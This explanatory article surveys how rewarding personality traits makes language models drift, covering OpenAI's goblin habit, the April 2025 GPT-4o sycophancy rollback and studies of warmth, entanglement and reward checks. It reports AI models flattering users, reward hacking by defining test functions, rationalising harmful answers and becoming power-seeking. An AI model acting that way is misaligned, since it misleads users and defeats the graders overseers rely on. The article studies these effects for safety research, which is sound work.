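Ace Linguist found "gremlin" in a chat with GPT-4o from November 2024 and "goblin" in one from March 2025, so the words appeared long before GPT-5.1. One person's chats can't show how common they were. OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier and links to a Reddit thread.

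These reports are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a 175% increase requires a starting rate above zero and a reward could have amplified an existing habit. But the reports suggest that the habit had an earlier source that OpenAI hasn't identified. OpenAI also hasn't said when it first used the Nerdy reward, so it's unclear how much of the earlier use, if any, the reward could explain.

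Ace Linguist suggests that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves "goblins" or "gremlins". The blogger notes that OpenAI reportedly made deals for data from both sites in 2024, but presents the link as speculation. A commenter in the Hacker News thread points instead to engineers, who say "gremlins in the machine" because the phrase conveys a lot in a few words. Either source could explain why a model had such metaphors available, but the reward explains much better why their use rose so sharply under one personality.

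*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, collected other guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few human raters had liked this style and that training had exaggerated their feedback. Alexander was right that training had exaggerated a preference, but OpenAI does not mention human raters.

The same post describes a small test in which its author questioned five GPT models for about an hour and found few goblins. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each gave ten answers about what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and none of the answers mentioned a goblin. The author took the results as evidence against an effect of training on feedback.

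The test was too small to support that conclusion. If a word appears in 1% of answers, about 90% of ten-answer samples won't contain it. Most of the questions also asked directly about creatures or favourite words, whereas users had complained about goblins in explanations of unrelated topics. The post quotes better evidence from Arena, a website where people compare models. Arena plotted successive GPT models' use of creature words on its site, where no instruction suppressed them, and confirmed the pattern.

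### Would another marker take its place?

Bogdanovici argues that if OpenAI removes the goblins, another marker of style will replace them. That depends on what OpenAI changes in training. If it had filtered out the word but kept the reward, training would still have rewarded playful language, and the model might have used raccoons or pigeons instead. OpenAI also removed the reward, so that incentive is gone. A new reward for playfulness could cause the same problem with a different word, which a filter would miss unless someone had thought to look for it.

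*The goblins are the paperclips*, a blog post, argues that people noticed the drift only because it took the form of a single odd noun, which anyone can search for. A gradual change in formatting, or in how confident a model sounds, would be harder to see. OpenAI's experience supports this. No failed test or unusual training metric revealed the problem, and OpenAI first counted goblins because one researcher happened to suggest the words. The post also argues that hidden cases are probably much more common than visible ones, which is plausible, but a single visible case can't establish it.

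There appear to be no published goblin rates for any model after GPT-5.5, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the fixes worked. The company replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The newer models have their own verbal habits. Researchers found heavy use of "rather than" in papers written by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported an increase in swearing. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward, but nobody has publicly done the same for either of these habits.

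## How does rewarding warmth or approval produce flattery?

Sycophancy means agreeing with users when they are wrong or giving them unearned praise. OpenAI could find the goblins by searching for a word, but sycophancy is harder to separate from the warmth a developer wants, because warm and sycophantic assistants both acknowledge feelings, offer reassurance and take the user's side when the user is right. They differ only when the user has a false belief or a bad plan.

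Cases where the user is wrong and should be corrected may be rare in the training data. Suppose that in 90 of 100 preference pairs the user is right and the more agreeable response is better, while in the other 10 the user is wrong and the correction is better. A reward model that scores only agreement ranks 90 pairs correctly. To get the other 10 right, it would have to detect which users are wrong, which is much harder than detecting a supportive tone.

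### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025).

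The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of OpenAI's reward signals has its own weight, so a new one can change the outcome even if the others stay the same. For example:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user feedback

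Suppose the primary reward gives an honest correction 1 point more than a flattering answer, while user feedback gives the flattering answer 2 points more. If user feedback has a weight w of 0.1 and the primary reward has the remaining 0.9, the correction leads by 0.7 points (0.9 − 0.2). If w is 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6), so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary reward still favours the correction by 1 point.

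OpenAI believes that something like this happened, but its explanation is partly a guess. It knows that it added the reward, that its tests generally looked good and that the released model was sycophantic. Its "early assessment" is that each change looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to the problem when combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly. OpenAI doesn't report in either post that it tested this explanation by retraining the model without the thumbs signal. In the first post, it also lists thumbs feedback among the signals it uses in training, without calling it new, so it's unclear how large a change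 the additional reward was.

Before the launch, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

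The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, consider an optional early-testing phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had already promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose from several default personalities, which later included Nerdy.

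### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic had found signs of this preference two years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which response people had chosen. It was right about 71% of the time on new pairs, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

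With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. People also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is mistaken.

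To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each, they produced a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. They used a preference model to choose the sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that gap may be because the bare correction had no explanation, so a longer correction that includes one is a fairer comparison. The model usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions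 got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise the truth, not whether they enjoyed being agreed with.

Optimising against the same preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to whether the user liked a text, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-n sampling from an earlier model made these repeated mistakes less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't be its only source.

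In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They therefore had a language model grade both how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two minus how often it was the less agreeable.

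| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that annotators generally like flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for agreement is strongest when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter (last row). Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study their values, shows a slight preference for disagreement in these cases. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the way people were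 asked may explain only part of this difference.

### When does optimisation increase sycophancy?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact condition. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the KL-penalised optimum, sycophancy on that prompt rises if, and only if:

Cov(A, e^(score/β)) > 0

Cov stands for covariance, calculated over the starting model's responses, and e^(score/β) is the usual multiplier on each response's probability. The covariance is positive when responses that endorse the belief receive a larger multiplier, on average, than responses that correct it. The size of the change is:

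change in rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀) / W

Here p is the starting model's rate of agreement, W₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing responses, W₀ is the average among corrections, and W is the average over all responses.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.2 points more than every correction. That is a slight preference, within the range that Sharma and colleagues measured. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model had agreed only once in 1,000 answers, the same reward would have raised the rate to 0.7%. A biased reward therefore has much less effect on a model that already corrects users reliably.

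When optimisation is gentle, only average scores matter, and sycophancy rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose corrections all score 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and the other 10%, the persuasive ones, score 0.5. Agreeing responses then average −0.13, so gentle optimisation reduces sycophancy. But with β at 0.1, the persuasive responses get a multiplier of about 148, which raises W₁ to about 15 while W₀ stays at 1. The policy becomes more sycophantic, even though the reward model scores most agreeing responses below corrections.

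The bias in the scores can come from the people who label the pairs. With unlimited data and a reward model that can represent their preferences exactly, agreement scores higher on average if the following quantity is positive:

average of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that people choose a given agreeing response over a given correction, and the average covers all such pairs. People can prefer agreement in most pairs and agreement can still score lower overall. For example, if P is 55% in nine pairs out of ten and 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.11.

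On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts in the paper's comparison of public reward models, agreeing with the user scored higher on average than correcting them. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and rarer on the rest. This result is nearly guaranteed, because best-of-n selects by the same scores. But the researchers had measured the score gap on another model's responses, so the gap does seem to carry over between models.

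They also conjecture that labels encourage more sycophancy when they come from the person who wrote the prompt, because that person may believe a misconception in it. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect this kind of label. Chatbot Arena users' strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

A developer who could detect sycophantic agreement could cancel the effect with a penalty. In the example with the 0.2-point gap, subtracting 0.2 points from each agreeing response would keep the rate at 20%. The paper proves that a penalty calculated this way prevents any increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but does not test it in training. The developer would need to know which beliefs are false, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

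### What happens when a model is trained to be warm?

GPT-4o was rewarded for users' approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied training for warmth instead. They took 3,667 responses from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be warmer without changing its content. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

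The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

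- **Any further training might do this.** They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in the error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
- **The models might have lost general ability.** Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **The answers might have been too short.** Warm answers were shorter, but after allowing for length the increase was still 7 points.
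- **The cause might be specific to fine-tuning.** Instructing three of the models to be warm, with no training, had similar effects, though they were smaller and less consistent.

This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so there was no reward model that could have drifted. The study shows that warmth and sycophancy are linked in the models themselves. GPT-4o was told to preserve every fact when it rewrote the responses, and a check of 50 of them found no general problem, so the models probably did not learn their mistakes from the examples. They may have learned the link from human text, because people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they are being kind. Or earlier preference training may have already rewarded warmth over accuracy.

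The researchers' definition of warmth may account for part of the effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which ask for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. Validating a feeling differs from validating a belief, but the two can sound very similar. Examples of warm disagreement, like that of a good therapist, could teach a model the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it.

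### What happens when supportiveness is rewarded?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a setup closer to character training with a reward. They had Claude Opus write a judge's grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, using a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded sycophancy anyway. The supportiveness instructions favoured responses to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony instructions rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

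For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge model that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. They then counted how often each copy wrongly agreed with a user.

| Training steps | Extra wrongful agreement when the value was rewarded (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

By the end of training, the copy rewarded for the value was more sycophantic than the copy trained with a neutral judge for all 20 values. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average sycophancy rate was 39.9% for models rewarded for the values and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. This 2-point difference is small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, rewarding the value increased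 sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

The experiment shows that rewarding a pleasant trait can increase flattery, and that the effect grows with training. The fault was in the description of the trait, not in a reward model's interpretation of it. A developer could have found this fault by reading the instructions, but an ordinary reward model has no instructions to check.

### How sycophantic are current models?

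The same researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The models wrongly agreed in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases, with some Claude models near the bottom of that range. They agreed more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34% on average) than with users who seemed open to it (14%).

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. This suggests that memory features can make an assistant more sycophantic without further training, as OpenAI had suspected in some cases.

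These messages were designed to cause trouble, so the rates don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and there appear to be no comparable results for their successors. But the range of rates shows that a helpful assistant doesn't have to be sycophantic in this way.

Results look worse when users ask whether they behaved well. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

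### If users like it, is the reward wrong?

Someone might object that none of this is drift, because users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model, and a reward that predicts what users like is working as intended. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* similarly treats sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. On this view, the developer's mistake was choosing the wrong target.

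The objection is right about some cases, such as a reward trained on thumbs-up clicks, which may predict those clicks very well. But approval is a proxy for what OpenAI wanted, since its Model Spec discourages sycophancy. The objection also doesn't cover rewards based on judge models, which chose sycophantic text far more often than people did in the comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

It also assumes that people who choose flattery want it. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers chose false answers more often when the misconception was harder to recognise, which suggests that many of them were trying to choose the true answer but found the false one convincing.

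In three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they were right. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Their immediate approval was therefore a poor guide to how the answers affected their relationships.

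This still doesn't establish what people would prefer on reflection. The participants might stand by their ratings even after learning about the effects, and some people may just want comfort. A better test would be to ask the same users again weeks later, once they knew how the advice had turned out, and compare those answers with their first reactions. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction goes in this direction. But if OpenAI measures satisfaction by how often people return, a flattering assistant could still score well, because Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to use the flattering assistant again.

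## Do the effects stay with the trait and prompt that were rewarded?

Often they don't. A habit that a developer rewards under one system prompt can appear under others, and training for one trait can change several more. Some of these side effects come from errors in the score. Others would happen even if the score measured the trait perfectly, because the model's traits are linked (known as trait entanglement), so strengthening one changes another.

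The formula for the KL-penalised optimum treats each prompt separately, so a reward given only under one prompt should not change answers to other prompts. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, which is why OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality could affect users who never chose it. Most of the experiments below trained models on written examples or preference pairs, and only a few used a reward.

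### From one prompt to others

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* tries to explain why some habits spread and others don't. It proposes that a model has a default persona, which it adopts when it has no system prompt and which also influences its answers under every other prompt. If so, the effects of training that alters the default persona should spread widely, while the effects of training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona should stay mostly with that prompt.

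The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B with four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising a user's arithmetic, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. They taught each habit under 15 different system prompts and trained a separate copy of each model for each combination of habit and prompt, which made 120 trained models. All of them learned from written examples and not from a reward. Qwen3-4B wrote the goblin examples under an instruction to mention a goblin every time.

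To measure how far a habit spread, they calculated its narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and in 10% under other prompts, the narrowness is 50 percentage points.

They also measured how far each prompt's persona was from the default before training. They placed the prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text, recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) at the last token of each input, and averaged them to get the prompt's persona vector. They then measured its cosine distance from the vector for no system prompt. This distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. Anthropic uses "persona vector" differently, for a direction in the activations that corresponds to one named trait.

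Habits learned under prompts close to the default tended to spread more widely. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how narrowly the habit stayed confined was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over the four habits. These correlations leave between half and two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and the researchers recommend using distance only to rank prompts, not to predict how far a habit will spread.

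How far the goblin habit spread varied with the prompt it was learned under. When Qwen3-4B learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When it learned the habit under the opening words of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was about 62 points, so the habit hardly spread, although in ChatGPT it did spread to other prompts.

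Training history might explain the difference. In a second experiment, the researchers first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt, then again under another prompt. The table gives averages over three choices of that prompt.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the second prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
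| One after the other | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68% was already present after the first stage. The second stage still added about 22 points under prompts it never used, whereas the same training alone had almost no effect under those prompts. Training a different habit first could also broaden the second. After goblin training, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

Users had occasionally seen ChatGPT mention goblins before GPT-5.1, so the default persona may already have had the habit when OpenAI rewarded goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt. That would fit the two-stage result, but nobody has tested it on OpenAI's models, and training with rewards may spread a habit differently from training on written examples.

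Closeness to the default persona doesn't fully explain the spread either. The researchers trained a model to answer web texts under the playful prompt exactly as it would with no prompt, which cut the distance between the two personas by more than 90%. When they then taught reward hacking under the playful prompt, it spread completely, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. But goblin mentions still had a narrowness of 51 points.

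### Confining a habit to its prompt

The same researchers propose a penalty to stop the spread. An ordinary KL penalty limits how far the model's answers move under the training prompt. Theirs limits how far they move under the default prompt, where the developer isn't trying to teach anything:

training loss + w × KL divergence from the original model, under the default prompt

With this penalty, Qwen3-4B trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under that prompt and in 4.5% under other prompts.

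They also tried it in reinforcement learning, where Qwen3-4B solved programming problems. The grader had a flaw that let a model get full marks for a wrong solution by defining the test function itself. These are the results under the training prompt.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
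| With the penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked in 42% to 55% of its answers across four prompts, including one that told it not to hack. With the new penalty, it hacked in at most 0.2% of its answers under each prompt. The ordinary penalty also stopped the hacking but seems to have prevented most of the useful learning, although accuracy varied by several points between repeated runs.

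The new penalty worked even under the training prompt, so it did more than confine the hack to that prompt. The researchers think it made the model less likely to try the hack at all, which left reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. This may be harder to achieve with a reward for character, because the starting model already used playful words and exclamation marks, so training would not have to discover them.

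The method also assumes that the developer wants the default persona to stay as it is. That is reasonable for an optional personality such as Nerdy, but if the developer wants to make the default assistant more curious, the penalty would discourage that change too.

### From one subject to others

A habit can also spread to subjects that the training never covered. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine or law, then counted such answers about other subjects. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the rates for a given pair of subjects fell close to a straight line, and all five models shared roughly the same line:

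position for the new subject = α + β × position for the training subject

(Here α and β are just the line's intercept and slope, not the KL penalty.)

Sycophancy appeared at about the same rate across domains. For example, a model that flattered users in 40% of its legal answers would do so in about 40% of its financial answers. Unsafe advice spread less completely.

Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay, reduced the spread mostly by making the model learn less of the habit. Training only the last three layers made unsafe advice spread less for the same amount of learning, but it made no difference for sycophancy. If a reward for warmth teaches flattery in one kind of conversation, a developer should therefore expect it in others too, though these experiments trained models on written examples rather than with a reward.

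### From one trait to others

*Side Effects of Character Training*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026, examines how training for each of 11 traits affects the other ten. It uses versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had trained on 11 constitutions, including humor, loving, sarcasm, goodness and a deliberately harmful one called misalignment.

The researchers scored all the models on all 11 constitutions with *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models judge one another. Two models answer a dilemma without seeing the constitution. A third model, drawn at random from the same group, reads the constitution and comments on each answer. It then picks the answer that fits the constitution better, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The group also includes the untrained Qwen model, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

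A statistical model turns these choices into a share of trust for each model. Judges with a larger share have more influence on everyone else's share, and all the shares add up to 1. The last step converts them to Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(number of models × share)

Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 points over the untrained model. A gain of 400 points means ten times the share, so 156 points means about 2.5 times. The gains ranged from 15 points for goodness to 241 for sycophancy.

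Every constitution except goodness lowered the model's goodness score, including the loving one. The model trained to be sarcastic scored higher on misalignment (+140) than the model trained to be misaligned (+115).

The result for the loving trait may follow partly from how the traits are defined. The goodness constitution asks for honesty even when it is hard to hear and says harsh truths are sometimes necessary. The loving constitution asks the model to avoid harshness and judgement and to validate people's feelings. A reward model that applied the loving constitution perfectly could still penalise some honest answers.

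The sarcasm result is harder to trust. In one published example, the sarcasm-trained model responds to a dilemma about an AI that could hide its growing powers from city officials by mocking the idea as "delightfully Orwellian". The judge took this as a preference for concealment and harm. A judge that takes irony literally can mistake it for endorsement, so some of the 140 points may come from misread sarcasm.

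The way *EigenBench* weights its judges adds to the doubt. It assumes that models which fit a constitution better are also better judges of it. On the misalignment constitution, this gives extra influence to the models that seem most harmful, including the sarcasm-trained model. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests weighting all judges equally in such cases.

Two results give some support for a real link. The misalignment-trained model also scored well on sarcasm (+52). In a separate test, models that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice scored higher on sarcasm and lower on goodness. However, both results come from the same judging method, so they could share its errors.

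The researchers also gave the untrained model each constitution as a system prompt. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared, and several prompts raised goodness. Even the misalignment prompt raised it, because the model resisted the instruction and answered the dilemmas ethically. The side effects therefore depend on the training as well as the trait's description. They could come from the preference pairs, because a different model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote every chosen response.

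These results come from one small model and one set of dilemmas about AI behaviour, and those dilemmas are a poor test of traits such as poeticism. The matrix shows that side effects are worth measuring, but it doesn't show which ones a larger assistant would have.

### When a later reward contradicts the character

Developers usually keep training a model after giving it a character, and a later reward may favour conduct that the character forbids. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They wrote three constitutions that share five rules. The model must not help anyone do serious harm, must tell the truth, must not cheat when its work is assessed, should favour America, and should prefer six particular cheeses. The last two rules are easy to measure because the original model had no such preferences. The first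 constitution gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from loyalty to America.

The researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution, then on examples, and then with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded it for following the constitution. After that, they rewarded the model for breaking a rule.

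One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a character reached 60% in the same time and had almost caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was still 65%. The rate rose about as slowly in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

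The habit stayed largely within the mathematical format, spreading a little to requests rewritten as code and barely at all to ordinary ones. This was probably because the researchers penalised harmful answers to requests in their ordinary form. OpenAI, by contrast, reports no penalty for goblins outside the Nerdy personality.

The character did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model, trained with the same reward, did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The reasons given in the constitution made little difference.

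In the other experiment, training used programming tasks with graders the models could exploit. The models with a character also learned to hack, even when about a quarter of the training was questions that rewarded following the constitution. But the character persisted on written tasks unlike the programming ones, where these models hacked about half as often as the original model.

Khursheed and colleagues point out that they designed these rewards to be unusually bad and trained only one model on each constitution. A reward for playfulness that slightly favours flattery would work against earlier honesty training much less strongly. Their results still suggest that developers can't rely on that training to withstand a later reward that consistently favours dishonesty.

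### Side effects of an accurate reward

How much of this would a better reward model prevent? Suppose each response has some amount of warmth, W, and honesty, H. Among the starting model's responses, both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is −0.3, so warmer answers tend to be slightly less honest. At the KL-penalised optimum with β at 0.5, the averages are:

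| Score | Average warmth | Average honesty |
|---|---|---|
| W (accurate) | 2.00 | −0.60 |
| W − 0.2H (biased against honesty) | 2.12 | −1.00 |
| W + 0.3H (honesty rewarded too) | 1.82 | 0 |

The accurate score does not include honesty, but honesty still falls by 0.6 through entanglement, because the warmest responses available tend to be less honest. The biased score lowers honesty by another 0.4, which is reward error. Correcting the reward model would recover only that 0.4. To keep honesty at its original level, the developer has to reward it too and accept a little less warmth.

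Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models are a real example of a side effect without reward error, since they became less accurate with no reward model involved. The closest test with a reward is Hunter, Terry and colleagues' *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026). They strengthened 24 traits in three models, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised training and reinforcement learning, though not every method on every model. In reinforcement learning, the reward was a judge model's score for the trait, and the same judge measured the result, so the reward had no error by that measure.

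Every method also changed traits it did not target, typically by between a fifth and a third as much as the targeted trait. Hunter and colleagues had first removed test questions that measured several traits at once, so overlapping questions are unlikely to explain this. However, if the policy learned to fool the judge, the experiment would not detect this, because the error would affect both the reward and the measurement.

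Some of the side effects were unexpected. After supervised training to be cooperative, models complied with more harmful requests and became more punitive. Models that learned to claim sentience often became more power-seeking. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of the side effects of supervised training correlated only moderately with the results, at about 0.35. Results from the same training on other models predicted the side effects much better, with a correlation of 0.71.

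Part of the change didn't depend on the trait. Hunter and colleagues call this part "drift", a narrower sense of the word than a reward model's drift from a trait. They found that it moved one Qwen model back towards its state before post-training. Something similar might explain why ten constitutions all lowered goodness in the cross-trait matrix. If so, the cause is further training in general, not a conflict between goodness and a trait such as poeticism. Training another model on a constitution with no particular trait would help to settle this.

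Khursheed and colleagues found a similar hint. Reinforcement learning after character training often weakened the preference for America, whether or not the new reward opposed the constitution. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived.

Entanglement also appears without training. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) changes a model's personality by adding a direction to its activations while it writes. Changing one trait also changed others, even after the researchers adjusted the directions so they no longer overlapped.

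A reward unrelated to character can still change it. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, which a program can check. The model got better at mathematics but slightly worse at staying in character in role-play, with its consistency score falling from 3.19 to 3.06. When each training prompt included a randomly chosen persona, mathematics improved just as much and the role-play score rose to 3.41. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompts.

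## How can a developer tell that the score has left the trait?

The score keeps rising whether or not the assistant shows more of the trait, so the developer needs other evidence. They can test the reward model before training, examine the policy while it trains, or evaluate the finished assistant. Every check misses something, and the markers that mislead a reward model can also mislead several of the checks.

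### Four versions of one response

The most direct test of a reward model separates the trait from a suspected marker. For each prompt, the developer prepares four versions of one response: with both the trait and the marker, with only the trait, with only the marker, and with neither. The reward model scores all four, and the developer averages the scores over many prompts. Here is an invented result for curiosity and exclamation marks:

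| Mean score | With exclamation marks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Not curious | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Curiosity adds 0.4 points to responses with exclamation marks (3.0 − 2.6) and 0.3 to responses without them (1.2 − 0.9), an average of 0.35. Exclamation marks add 1.8 points to curious responses and 1.7 to dull ones, an average of 1.75, which is five times the effect of curiosity. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this reward model gives the dull response with exclamation marks an 80% chance of being preferred to the curious response without them.

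An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If every test pair compares a response that has both features with one that has neither, their scores differ by 2.1 points, and the reward model assigns an 89% probability to the right response being preferred.

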